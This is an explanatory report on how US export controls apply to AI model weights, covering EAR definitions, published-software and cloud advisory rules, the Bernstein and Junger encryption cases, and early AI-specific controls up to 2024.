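# Export controls on frontier AI model weights and how they apply to open, licensed and API-served models

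## What model weights are and how US export controls work

Export controls are government rules on what goods, software and technical knowledge people may send abroad, to whom, and for what purpose. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, administers the controls on dual-use items, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS has tightened its controls on advanced AI chips since October 2022. Applying export controls to AI models is newer and far less settled. Most of the difficulty concerns a model's weights, which are the numbers that it learns in training and that make it work.

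A developer can publish the weights, give them privately to a customer, or keep them and answer customers' queries from servers it chooses. The law treats these cases differently because export controls apply when an item crosses a border or knowledge passes to a foreign person. Publishing makes the weights available to anyone, and US rules generally do not control published technology and software. Supplying the weights privately sends a file to an identifiable recipient, much like shipping machine parts. When the developer only answers queries, its customers never receive the weights, and lawyers disagree about whether a foreigner's use of the model is an export.

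### Weights and the three ways of supplying a model

A language model's weights are numbers. Software converts the user's text into numbers too, and combines them with the weights, layer after layer, to predict the next piece of text. The weights are close to random before training, which adjusts them slightly, over and over, until the predictions improve. For the largest models, this takes enormous computing power. The file of trained weights and the model's architecture, which is the plan for how to arrange the weights and in what order to calculate, are enough to run the model.

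The law professor Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, describes weights as billions of numbers that let anyone with enough computing power run their own copy. Weights are an unusual thing to control because a copied file is the finished product, whereas someone who steals the blueprints of a jet engine still has to build a factory and learn to use it. The copy performs exactly as the original does, and the copier pays none of the cost of training. The holder can also train it further, including to remove the developer's safeguards. Running a large model still requires specialised chips, though it takes far less computing than training the model did.

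A weight file's size is the number of weights multiplied by the storage each one takes. At two bytes per weight, a common format, a model with 100 billion weights fills about 200 gigabytes, and one with a trillion fills about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit per second, the smaller file takes about 27 minutes to send and the larger about four and a half hours. Quantization, which stores each weight less precisely, can cut file sizes and transfer times to a quarter, usually with some loss of quality. Developers of the leading closed models seldom disclose how many weights they have, so these figures only illustrate scale.

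| Way of supply | Who holds the weights | What the user receives | Can the developer end access? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Anyone who downloads them | The file | No |
| Private supply | The developer and the customer or cloud host | The file, or answers from the host's copy | Only through contract terms or technical locks |
| API service | The developer, on servers it chooses | Answers | Yes, at once |

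Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. A closed-weight model is one whose developer has not published the weights, so licensed and API-served models are both closed-weight. An API (application programming interface) is the channel through which a customer's software sends queries to a model and receives the answers.

Cloud hosting fits more than one category in the table. When a developer gives a copy of its model to a cloud company that sells access to its own clients, the cloud company receives the weights, so that step is a private supply. The clients send queries and get answers, as they would from the developer. An exporter has to analyse the two steps separately and may reach a different result for each.

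The location of the servers matters too. A developer that serves a model only from Virginia keeps the weights in the United States. If it installs a second copy in Dublin to give European customers faster answers, it has sent the weights abroad, even though no customer receives them.

### The statute, the regulations and their aims

Congress gave the Commerce Department its main authority over dual-use exports in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA). Under ECRA, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The regulations include the Commerce Control List, which covers items that BIS considers sensitive enough to describe individually.

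BIS (2026) states that its purpose is to advance national security, foreign policy and economic objectives, and to promote American leadership in strategic technology. The older, more specific reasons for control are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, missiles, regional stability, crime control and terrorism. The interest in AI comes from two separate worries, misuse and rivalry with China. On misuse, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. They also note growing evidence of AI use in real cyberattacks. On rivalry with China, the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the chip controls as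 an effort to limit the computing power that companies headquartered in China can obtain for frontier models.

Export controls address foreign access to model weights better than they address misuse. A licence requirement can keep a weights file from a foreign company, but it does little to stop an American from misusing the same file at home.

### The questions an exporter asks

An item must first be "subject to the EAR", which means within BIS's jurisdiction, for the controls to apply. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* covers everything located in the United States and everything of US origin wherever it is, so the unpublished weights of an American model are subject to the EAR by default. Published technology and software generally are not. Some foreign-made items are also covered because of their American content. For most items the threshold is 25 per cent of the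 value, or 10 per cent for the most restricted destinations. A foreign software package worth $1 million that contains $200,000 of controlled American code would therefore be subject to the EAR when sent to those destinations, but not when sent to most others.

Many items subject to the EAR are exported without a licence, and BIS warns against confusing being subject to the regulations with needing a licence.

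Next comes classification: what is the item? BIS's *Definitions of Terms* divides items into commodities, software and technology.

- A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology. An AI chip is a commodity.
- Software is a collection of one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium, and a program is a sequence of instructions that a computer can carry out. The code that loads a model and runs it is software.
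- Technology is information necessary for the development, production, use, operation, installation, maintenance or repair of an item, among other activities. The design files for a chip are technology.

Model weights are hard to classify under these rules. They are numbers rather than instructions, so they are a poor match for "software", and it takes some argument to treat them as "technology", which here means information about another item. BIS chose technology when it created an entry for them under Export Control Classification Number (ECCN) 4E091. An ECCN identifies each line of the control list. In 4E091, the 4 stands for the computer category, the E stands for technology, and the last three digits identify the entry. ECCN 3A090, which covers advanced chips, is in category 3 (electronics) and group A (equipment and components). ECCN 4E091 came with the January 2025 rule, which required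 licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, according to a summary by the congressional auditor GAO. BIS never enforced the entry and deleted it in November 2026.

An item that is subject to the EAR but matches no entry on the list is classified as EAR99. An exporter who is unsure may ask BIS for a classification, which BIS must provide. EAR99 items can usually be exported without a licence, but RPI, a technical university in New York State, cautions its researchers that they can still need one because of an embargo, the recipient or the use. Even an EAR99 medical device bound for Iran has to go through licensing procedures at the Treasury Department.

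BIS also tells exporters to ask where the item is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. It sorts destination countries into groups. The most important for AI is Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. BIS also keeps an Entity List of organisations to which exports need a licence that other buyers in the same country might not need. Licence requirements can also depend on use. Since November 2026, an exporter of advanced chips has needed a licence to send them anywhere in the world if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in D:5 countries or Macau.

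Under these rules, "knows" includes being aware that something is highly probable. BIS infers this awareness from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts, so a seller gains no protection by deliberately not asking what a customer plans to do.

If the answers indicate that a licence is required, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission to export without a licence on stated conditions. BIS's *15 CFR 740.13* (2016) sets out one such exception, "Technology and software - unrestricted", which lets a company send bug fixes to foreign customers. If no exception applies, the exporter applies to BIS for a licence and waits for a decision.

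BIS publishes review policies that tell licence applicants what to expect. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant shows a good reason to approve it. BIS applied this policy to certain advanced chips bound for China and Macau until January 2026, when its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced it with case-by-case review. A licence requirement with a presumption of denial is close to a ban, so the review policy can matter as much to a company planning a sale as the requirement itself.

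### What counts as an export

The legal definition of an export covers more than things that leave the country, and most of the hard cases about models depend on exactly what it covers.

BIS defines an **export** first as an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States, in any manner. A developer in California that uploads weights to a customer's server in Germany has exported them, just as if it had mailed a hard drive. An exception covers unclassified technology and software under end-to-end encryption, provided that only the sender and the intended recipient can decrypt the data and that the sender does not deliberately store it in a D:5 country. An encrypted backup of weights in Ireland could qualify, but a working copy there is less likely to, since a server ordinarily has to decrypt the weights to run the model.

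BIS calls it a **reexport** when an item still subject to the EAR moves from one foreign country to another. For example, if the German customer forwards the weights to its subsidiary in Singapore, the EAR applies to that transfer.

An **in-country transfer** is a change in an item's user or use within the same foreign country. The German customer would make one by passing the weights to another German firm. A change of use alone is enough. Morrison Foerster explain that, under the November 2026 rule, a data centre abroad that has served local banks may need a licence for the chips it already has if it begins to sell large amounts of computing power to a Chinese company.

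A **release** reveals technology or source code to a foreign person, through inspection or a spoken or written exchange. An engineer who lets a foreign visitor read controlled chip designs on a screen has released them. Sharing a password can have the same consequences if the person sharing it knows it will give someone unauthorised access to controlled files.

When a release to a foreign person happens inside the United States, BIS treats it as a **deemed export** to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. A laboratory in Texas that shows controlled chip designs to an Indian citizen on a work visa is treated as exporting them to India. If that person had already become a Canadian citizen, the export would be to Canada. Lawful permanent residents of the United States are not foreign persons for this purpose.

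The deemed export rule covers technology and source code but expressly excludes object code, the form of a program that a machine can execute directly. Classifying weights as technology therefore brought them under the rule, which had practical effects inside the laboratories. Rozenshtein points out that a control on the weights of an API-served model would not affect its ordinary users, who never receive them, but would restrict the developer's employees who are neither US citizens nor permanent residents.

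Whether export controls apply to foreigners' use of such a model is disputed. BIS has long held that a company does not make an export when it hosts software on an American server and lets foreigners use it, provided they don't download it or receive any code, licence key or controlled technology. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that the November 2026 rule materially narrows this position but does not entirely overturn it.

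**Foreign direct product rules** apply the EAR to items made abroad using specified American technology, software or equipment. An advanced AI chip from a factory in Taiwan that depends on such equipment is subject to the EAR even if the chip has never been in the United States. These rules extend American chip controls to a supply chain located largely in Asia.

### Is-informed letters and penalties

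Most licence requirements appear in published rules, but BIS can also write to a single company to inform it that a given export needs a licence from then on. The trade calls this an is-informed letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) ties the power to a provision of ECRA on activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. BIS has used it fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China, and very probably used it in June 2026 to restrict foreign access to two Anthropic models. The letters are designed to let BIS act quickly, but the government does not publish them, so competitors and the public cannot see what standard BIS applied. A broader public rule often follows only later.

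The penalties are heavy enough that companies tend to comply before disputing a rule. Under the U.S. Code, a person who wilfully violates the controls faces a criminal fine of up to $1 million for each violation, and an individual can go to prison for up to 20 years. For violations generally, the statute sets civil penalties at $300,000 or twice the value of the transaction, and BIS raises the fixed sum each year for inflation. BIS's *Penalties* gives the maximum from January 2025 as $374,474 or twice the transaction value, whichever is greater. An unlicensed $50 million deal to supply a model therefore exposes the seller to a civil penalty of up to $100 million. BIS can also deny a violator its export privileges, which could cost a company with customers around the world more than any fine.

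## Published code and cloud software before large models, 1992 to 2020

The two rules that matter most for the supply of AI models predate those models. The first is that published software is generally outside the EAR, and a dispute over encryption in the 1990s tested how far it applied. The second, on using software remotely, comes mainly from three letters BIS wrote between 2009 and 2014, when companies were beginning to rent out computers and programs over the internet.

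### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the early 1990s the State Department licensed exports of encryption software under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules for weapons. William Lowell, a State Department official, gave the reason in a statement to the court in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (9th Cir. 1999). As encryption products spread, he said, foreign intelligence targets would find it easier to keep vital information from the United States.

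An encryption program is also text, which a researcher may want to publish in a journal or on a website. The U.S. government treated some of that publishing as arms export. Philip Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP) in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. Federal prosecutors opened a criminal investigation but closed it in January 1996 without charging him, so no court decided whether putting PGP online had been an export.

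### Bernstein and Junger

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote a program called Snuffle partly to make a political point. The State Department controlled encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which turn an input into a short output that is impractical to reverse. Bernstein used Snuffle to show how to build an encryption system around a hash function, which he thought made the distinction absurd. The source code filled fewer than four printed pages and left out the hash function, so it could not encrypt anything by itself.

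In 1992 Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish the source code for Snuffle, a paper about it, and a set of instructions in English. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995, and the department gave up its claim over the paper four months later.

Bernstein won in the trial court. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, Judge Marilyn Patel ruled in April 1996 that source code is speech under the First Amendment. In December 1996 she held that the ITAR licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a rule that requires people to get official permission before they speak. President Clinton had just moved control of civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, so Bernstein added Commerce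 to the suit. In August 1997 Patel ruled against the new regulations too.

Commerce had kept much of the old system. Its regulations controlled source code on a floppy disk but not the same code in print. They also defined "export" more broadly for encryption than for other software. Putting an encryption program on a website counted as an export unless the person posting it took adequate precautions to stop transfers abroad. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and applicants could not challenge a refusal in court.

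A three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit upheld Patel's ruling two to one in May 1999. The government argued that source code differs from a recipe or a blueprint because it can control a computer without conveying anything to the user. Judge Betty Fletcher answered that programmers write source code for people to read, and that cryptographers use it to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. She also rejected the premise that speech loses its protection if it has a useful function, writing that computers would soon obey spoken commands and that this should not let the government license speech as it pleased.

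Judge Thomas Nelson dissented. He accepted that academics such as Bernstein sometimes use code to communicate, but thought that nearly everyone else wants encryption code to encrypt data. He therefore considered exporting it closer to conduct than to speech. Judge Myron Bright, who voted with Fletcher, saw merit in that view and suggested that the Supreme Court might take the case.

Fletcher kept the holding narrow. The majority objected to a licensing scheme that applied directly to scientific expression, gave officials unlimited discretion and lacked procedural safeguards. It did not hold that all software is expressive, and it expressed no view on object code, the form that a machine executes. The government also had not tried to show that publishing Snuffle would directly and immediately endanger national security, a showing that courts have said might justify a prior restraint.

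On 30 September 1999, less than five months after issuing the opinion, the court withdrew it and voted to rehear the case before a larger panel, in an order also titled *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999). The government changed its regulations before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the appeals court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. Patel ruled against him in July 2003 because he lacked standing, the legal stake a person needs to sue. People still cite *Bernstein* for the idea that code is speech, but the case left no appellate decision that binds other courts.

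Peter Junger, the plaintiff in *Junger*, taught a course on computers and the law in Ohio and wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. In 1997 BIS's predecessor, the Bureau of Export Administration, told him that its encryption entry, ECCN 5D002, covered four of his five programs. He could export a printed chapter of his textbook without a licence, but an electronic copy would need one if it contained controlled code.

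The trial judge ruled for the government in July 1998, finding encryption source code more functional than expressive. The Sixth Circuit, which covers Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, reversed that decision in *Junger v. Daley* in April 2000. It held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. Chief Judge Boyce Martin compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians can.

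For Martin, the code's function mattered at a later step, when a court weighs the government's reasons for a restriction. The government must then show that the harm is real and that the rule will reduce it directly and materially, and national security can outweigh the speaker's interest. The record did not settle which interest should prevail. The judges sent the case back so the trial court could consider Junger's claims under regulations that the government had just rewritten.

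The two cases established less than people commonly believe. One federal appeals court has held that source code is protected speech, but it left room for export controls. Neither court considered model weights, and the debate over whether publishing them is protected speech began only when people proposed to control them.

### From a licence to a notice

The rewritten regulations helped people who publish encryption code more than either lawsuit did. Clinton's 1996 transfer had changed the agency in charge but kept the licence requirement. In January 2000 the Commerce Department issued a rule that let people post publicly available encryption source code without a licence. Posting still counted as an export, but the person posting the code only had to email the government its internet address or a copy, and did not have to wait for an answer.

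Replacing the licence with a notice removed officials' power to refuse permission, which the Ninth Circuit panel had objected to most. The government still got a record of what people had published and where. In March 2021, BIS limited the notice requirement to non-standard cryptography, meaning proprietary or unpublished methods, so someone who posts code for a well-known encryption method no longer has to notify anyone.

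The ordinary rule on published software never fully applied to encryption. Encryption software published only as object code stays subject to the EAR unless the corresponding source code is also public and meets the conditions for release, including any required notice.

### What counts as published

The ordinary rule is in section 734.7 of the EAR. BIS simplified its structure in 2016 and said that it was keeping the same scope. Under the eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, from the government's online edition of its regulations, unclassified technology or software is published, and therefore outside the EAR, once it is "available to the public without restrictions upon its further dissemination". The section gives five examples:

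- subscriptions open to anyone who wants to obtain or buy the material;
- libraries and other collections open to the public;
- unlimited distribution at a conference, seminar or trade show that the interested public can generally attend;
- public dissemination in any form, including posting on a public website;
- sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, editors, researchers or conference organisers, with the intention of making it public if they accept it.

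A developer does not have to publish at home before exporting. Older official guidance in *15 C.F.R. Supplement No. 1 to Part 734* explained that the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. A scientist could therefore send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal without a licence. The same reasoning applies to uploading a file to a public website hosted abroad.

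Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), a company selling software by mail order needed no licence if it charged no more than the cost of production and distribution. The current text has no such price cap. A file can qualify as published even if its author keeps the copyright, because copyright does not count as a restriction on dissemination, though a contract that forbids recipients to pass the file on does.

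One commenter on the 2016 changes pointed out that, as drafted, they would free controlled technology from control once it was published. Another called internet posting a "loophole", since the site might be obscure and the file might stay up only briefly. BIS made no change and answered in *Revisions to Definitions in the Export Administration Regulations* (2016) that technology or software published as section 734.7 describes is not subject to the EAR. It agreed that the definition does not address people who post material belonging to someone else, and left such cases to other laws.

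### The exception for firearm files

BIS showed in 2020 that it could narrow the exclusion. That January it published a rule to take over control of many civilian firearms from the State Department, whose rules on publishing are stricter, and the transfer took effect in March. Centre Law Group's *Publication is not a Panacea* explains that putting information online is not enough to free it from control under ITAR. The information must become public in a way that the regulations recognise or with the State Department's explicit approval. Without a special provision, the transfer would have let anyone end the control on a gun's plans by posting them online.

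BIS added a paragraph to section 734.7 that keeps certain software and technology for producing a firearm, or its frame or receiver (the part that houses the firing mechanism), subject to the EAR even after someone posts it online. The file must be in an electronic format such as AMF, used for 3D printing, or G-code, which directs machine tools, and it must be "ready for insertion" into equipment that can make the part. A magazine article on how gunsmiths make a receiver would normally count as published, but a file that a hobbyist can load into a 3D printer to make one would not.

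A court order of 6 March 2020 delayed the exception's full effect by stopping the transfer of these files to Commerce. The government announced in the Federal Register's *Control of Firearms, Guns, Ammunition and Related Articles* (2021) that the transfer had gone ahead after another court lifted the order.

The Code of Federal Regulations (2018) contained only the encryption exception. BIS later added the firearms exception by amending its own regulation, without a new act of Congress, and defined it by what a file can do in a machine. Government lawyers had defended the encryption controls on much the same ground in *Bernstein*. BIS could do the same for another kind of file, but it would have to add that kind of file to section 734.7, so that publication no longer exempts it from the EAR, and attach a licence requirement, because an item can be subject to the EAR without needing a licence.

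### Three letters on cloud computing

Published code can spread anywhere, but cloud software raised the opposite difficulty because customers could use a program that never moved. Brookings (2016) described an inherent tension between cloud services, which are supposed to spare people from tracking where their data travels, and export controls, which consist largely of restrictions on such movements. BIS dealt with the difficulty through advisory opinions, which are letters answering companies' questions about how the rules apply to particular facts.

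In January 2009, BIS answered an unnamed company's question about businesses that rent out computing power over the internet. Customers store data or run programs on the provider's machines, and the provider cannot see what they run. BIS said this service is outside the EAR because the provider sends the user no commodity, software or technology. The provider does make an export if it sends a foreign customer controlled software or an unpublished technical manual to help them connect.

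BIS concluded that a cloud provider need not ask about a customer's nationality. The provider does need a licence if it knows that its service will directly assist chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or missile work in certain countries. It is not normally the exporter of what a customer produces on its machines and takes away. A customer abroad cannot be the exporter either, since the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States. BIS did not say who the exporter would be in that case.

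The letter also dealt with an existing restriction on remote use, which BIS had attached to hardware exports. BIS allowed some powerful computers to go abroad without a licence on condition that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria could not use them, in person or over a network. It decided that this condition did not apply where a cloud service pooled many machines and nobody could tell which one a user had reached.

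In January 2011, BIS said that a cloud provider was not making a deemed export when a foreign network administrator it employed saw controlled technology that a customer had stored on its servers, because the provider was not an exporter. A deemed export here would have been one to the administrator's country.

In Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011), the lawyer Clif Burns attacked the logic of the 2011 letter, arguing that a person who shows controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a deemed exporter precisely because he has not exported anything in the usual sense. Burns also complained that BIS had said nothing about the customer, who might be liable for choosing a service whose foreign staff could read the customer's files. The law firm Nixon Peabody (2011) likewise warned that the 2009 and 2011 letters covered few situations and put the burden of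 compliance on the user. Burns's objection to the logic seems right. In any case, the 2011 letter concerned material that customers had put on the servers, so a company whose foreign employees can open its own controlled files can take little reassurance from it.

The last letter, from November 2014, covered the service closest to the way people now use AI models. A company described a "cloud-based storefront" where customers use all the features of a program without downloading it. Unlike in the 2009 case, where customers brought their own programs to rented machines, the provider supplied the program as well.

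BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) also concluded that software is not exported when a foreign user sends data to an American server and gets results back, because the software stays on the server. Even officials of foreign governments that needed a licence to receive restricted encryption software could use it on a server in the United States. A company could also send classified encryption software to a non-government host in most other countries to set up a storefront there. A licence exception covered that export, and a foreign government's later use of the software was not a reexport.

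BIS added that such an arrangement may still involve an export of technology, even though it involves no export of software, but did not elaborate. The obvious case is a program that returns controlled technical information along with its results, in which case what the user receives would matter more than where the program runs.

The letters do not protect a provider from every American restriction. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* pointed out that a company serving a user in Iran would be exporting a service to Iran in breach of the Treasury Department's sanctions, regardless of BIS's view of the software. An advisory opinion is also weaker than a regulation. BIS warns that its answers do not commit it to granting a licence later, and it cautioned in the 2009 letter that different facts could lead to different obligations. Still, BIS's *Advisory Opinions*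 page listed all three letters in 2026, and by then companies had relied on them for years.

### The 2016 definitions

In June 2016 BIS rewrote its basic definitions, partly to bring them closer to the State Department's and partly to deal with electronic transfers and cloud storage. The changes took effect that September. In the accompanying explanation, BIS stated the reasoning of the cloud letters more generally, writing that the EAR regulate commodities, software and technology but do not control services as such. It named two exceptions: help with missiles and with chemical or biological weapons, and servicing an item involved in a violation.

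The new definition of release depended on whether a foreign person actually learns something. A factory visitor who glances at a machine has not necessarily learned how to build it. BIS wrote that "theoretical or potential access" to technology or software is likewise not a release, because such access reveals nothing. If a foreign employee's account can open a folder of controlled designs but she never opens it, nothing has been released to her. Some commenters asked BIS to add the word "actually" to the regulation. BIS declined because it considered the meaning already clear, so it stated the principle most plainly in its explanation of the rule, rather than in the rule itself.

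BIS also decided that a hacker who uses a stolen password to copy controlled technology from a database is responsible for the release, and the company that stored the technology there is not. The company would be liable if it had conspired with the hacker, or had stored the technology there knowing that the hacker would take it unlawfully.

The exclusion of object code from deemed exports also reflects how much a person can learn, since it is far easier to learn how a program works from source code than from object code. An Indian engineer in Texas can run a controlled program in compiled form without a deemed export, but her employer makes a deemed export if it lets her read the source code. A company that sends the compiled program to India has still exported it.

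The exception for end-to-end encrypted files, in section 734.18, also dates from 2016. The encryption must meet a named federal standard or be at least as effective. Before 2016, a company that used cloud storage could export technology without knowing it if its provider moved a backup to another country.

BIS's first draft would have required the data to stay encrypted from the sender to the final recipient. Companies objected that their systems routinely decrypt and re-encrypt data, for instance to scan it for viruses. BIS therefore allowed decryption inside the sender's or the recipient's "security boundary", the part of a network that one organisation controls. That boundary may not extend across a national border, and no outside party may have the means to decrypt the data. A company sending a file from its Ohio office to its Dublin office must encrypt the file before it leaves the United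 States and keep it encrypted until it reaches the Dublin office's systems.

The bar on deliberate storage covered Russia as well as arms-embargoed countries, but it did not cover internet traffic that only passes through them. BIS also confirmed that being able to access a properly encrypted file is not a release. The cloud company that holds the file can copy it between machines without receiving the technology inside.

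In effect, BIS shifted control from the transfer of an encrypted file to its decryption. Anyone who uses a key or password to release controlled technology to a foreigner, or who knowingly shares one, needs whatever authorisation an ordinary export would need. A company therefore cannot avoid a licence by sending a foreign customer an encrypted file and then sending the password separately.

### Which rule fits which way of supply

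An open release of a model fits section 734.7 because the developer puts the file where anyone may download it and pass it on. The file is then outside the EAR unless BIS has written an exception for it.

An API fits the cloud letters, especially the one from 2014, because the user works with the provider's software without receiving it. Whether the letters apply depends on where the provider keeps that software and what the API's answers contain, and in 2026 lawyers disagreed about how far the reasoning extended to AI models. A developer that gives unpublished weights to a foreign customer, or installs them on a server abroad, cannot rely on either the published-code rule or the cloud letters. It is making an ordinary export, which may need a licence.

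## Why model weights were left uncontrolled, 2018 to 2024

Before January 2025, a developer that sent unpublished model weights abroad was exporting them, but it seldom needed a licence because no entry on the Commerce Control List described model weights. In 2018 Congress had ordered the government to identify technologies that mattered to national security but were missing from the existing control lists, and BIS named artificial intelligence among the first candidates. By the end of 2024 BIS had written only one control specifically for AI software, a temporary one covering a tool for analysing images of the ground.

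### The search for emerging technologies

The order is in section 1758 of ECRA. Under that part of the U.S. Code, the President must run a continuing process in which the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. Before choosing one, the agencies have to consider:

- how far other countries have developed it;
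- what a control would do to its development in the United States;
- whether a control would actually limit its spread abroad.

The agencies must also let the public comment. Once they have identified a technology, the Commerce Department must control it, at a minimum by requiring a licence for exports to countries under a US embargo, including an arms embargo. China is under a US arms embargo, so identifying a class of AI model as an emerging technology would have obliged the department to require licences for exports there. The department may publish a rule or start by informing one company that it needs a licence. The statute does not require a licence for a finished item that the seller generally offers to its customers, which could include a model sold on standard terms.

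BIS began its search for emerging technologies to control in November 2018 with *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), a notice asking for comments on 14 categories, from biotechnology to hypersonics. The AI and machine learning category had 11 entries, including neural networks, reinforcement learning, computer vision, natural language processing, deepfakes, AI cloud technologies and AI chips. The entries name methods and uses, and none distinguishes a trained model from the techniques for training it. A control on all natural language processing would have covered machine translation, which the notice gives as an example.

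BIS explained that these technologies were already subject to the EAR, but that it controlled them only for embargoed countries, countries designated as supporters of terrorism, and restricted end uses and end users. The law firm ArentFox Schiff's *Commerce Department Requests Public Comments for Emerging Technologies’ Export Controls* (2018) described the categories as being under "lower level" controls, such as the EAR99 classification. BIS's description predated the release of ChatGPT by four years, but it was still a fair account of American law on model weights at the end of 2024.

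### Why no general control followed

BIS first gave the public one month to respond, then extended the deadline to 10 January 2019. *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a paper for a commission that advises Congress on China, counted 246 responses from companies, academics and others. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) describes them as largely hostile. Commenters wanted BIS to pick out specific technologies instead of controlling whole categories whose effect on national security nobody had yet assessed.

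Flynn (2020), in *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, argued against a broad control. He compared general AI software to a machinist's shop, where engineers make specialised tools. American companies had built most of the popular software and given it away, because outside programmers then improved it for free and new employees arrived already trained in it. A control would have cut American researchers off from a community that worked largely online and would not have kept the software from China, which already had it. He also warned that limits on what researchers could share with foreign colleagues would drive talent away, since immigrants made up more than half of Silicon Valley's technology workers.

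Flynn accepted controls on trained systems built for a particular sensitive use, such as surveillance, and thought existing rules mostly covered them. However, he assumed that each trained system could do only one narrow task. The large language models of 2023 did not fit that assumption. They were general-purpose, but they were also expensive finished products that many developers kept secret and sold. Flynn's point that companies wanted their software to spread is a weak objection to controlling weights that a company is already trying to protect.

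BIS also had trouble interpreting its mandate. ECRA defines neither "emerging" nor "foundational", and BIS spent years asking the public what the words meant. Rafaelof found that BIS's expert committee did not meet under its new mandate until May 2020, and concluded that the Commerce Department had so far failed to carry out its responsibilities. In May 2022, BIS's *Commerce Control List* (2022), a proposal to control four marine toxins, acknowledged that sorting technologies into the two classes had sometimes delayed controls. BIS stopped making the distinction and began calling them all "Section 1758 technologies".

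The preference for acting with allies also delayed controls, since an American control does little if a buyer can get the same thing from Germany or Japan. ECRA requires the State Department to propose each identified technology to the relevant international group. When members of the China commission complained about the pace in September 2021, BIS's acting head, Jeremy Pelter, said the agency would look for ways to speed up but would not abandon its work with other countries just to publish controls sooner, Export Compliance Daily (2021) reported.

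The process did produce controls on other things. In June 2020 BIS listed 24 items related to chemical and biological weapons, pathogens and associated equipment. BIS's *Implementation of Certain 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions on Four Section 1758 Technologies* (2022) added two materials for making chips, a type of chip-design software and a technology for gas turbines. Engineers can describe such items by their composition or function, and other countries had agreed to control many of them. BIS had no comparable description of a dangerous AI model until January 2025, when it adopted one based on the amount of computing used in training.

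Cremean thinks agencies held back because most controls on AI software would not work. That may well have influenced them, particularly for open models, but in its documents from the period, BIS wrote more about definitions and agreement with allies.

The lack of a list also affected the screening of foreign investment. Foreign investors in certain American companies must notify the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens such deals, if the company works on a listed emerging technology. Rafaelof cites an estimate that American AI startups took in just over $17 billion of foreign investment between 2019 and 2020. With clear definitions, investors would probably have had to notify the committee of some of those deals.

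### The geospatial software control

The exception came on 6 January 2020. BIS's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) imposed a licence requirement for every country except Canada on software for training a deep convolutional neural network, a type of model suited to images, to analyse geospatial images and three-dimensional maps made of points. The software had to do all of the following:

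1. let the user mark objects, such as vehicles or houses, through a graphical interface, to collect examples of what to look for and what to ignore;
2. adjust the scale, colour and rotation of the positive examples so that they vary less;
3. train the network to detect the object from the examples;
4. use the trained network to find the object in new images by matching its pattern of rotation.

BIS's 2020 control on a type of machine learning software did not cover a program that lacked the graphical interface but did everything else. It also did not cover the weights of the finished network, because a weight file has no interface and does not train anything. Classifying the weights as technology would not have brought them under the control either. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Publishes a Temporary Unilateral Control on a Type of Machine Learning* (2020) noted that the rule covered only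 software, not the technology for developing or using it.

The rule did restrict sharing source code inside the United States. A company needed a licence to show the code to an employee from any country but Canada who was on a work visa, even if that employee had written it.

BIS gave the software the code 0D521, which belongs to the temporary 0Y521 series. BIS created the series in 2012 for items that may give the United States a significant military or intelligence advantage but do not yet have a permanent entry. The 0 stands for the miscellaneous category, the Y for the type of item (D for software), and the 5 for a control that only the United States applies. BIS reviews licence applications case by case, and the only licence exception is for US government agencies.

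Akin Gump called 0D521 the first dual-use control explicitly for a kind of AI software, but did not consider it the emerging-technology control that Congress had asked for. The firm suspected that BIS chose the older procedure because it took effect immediately, while controls under section 1758 required public comment first.

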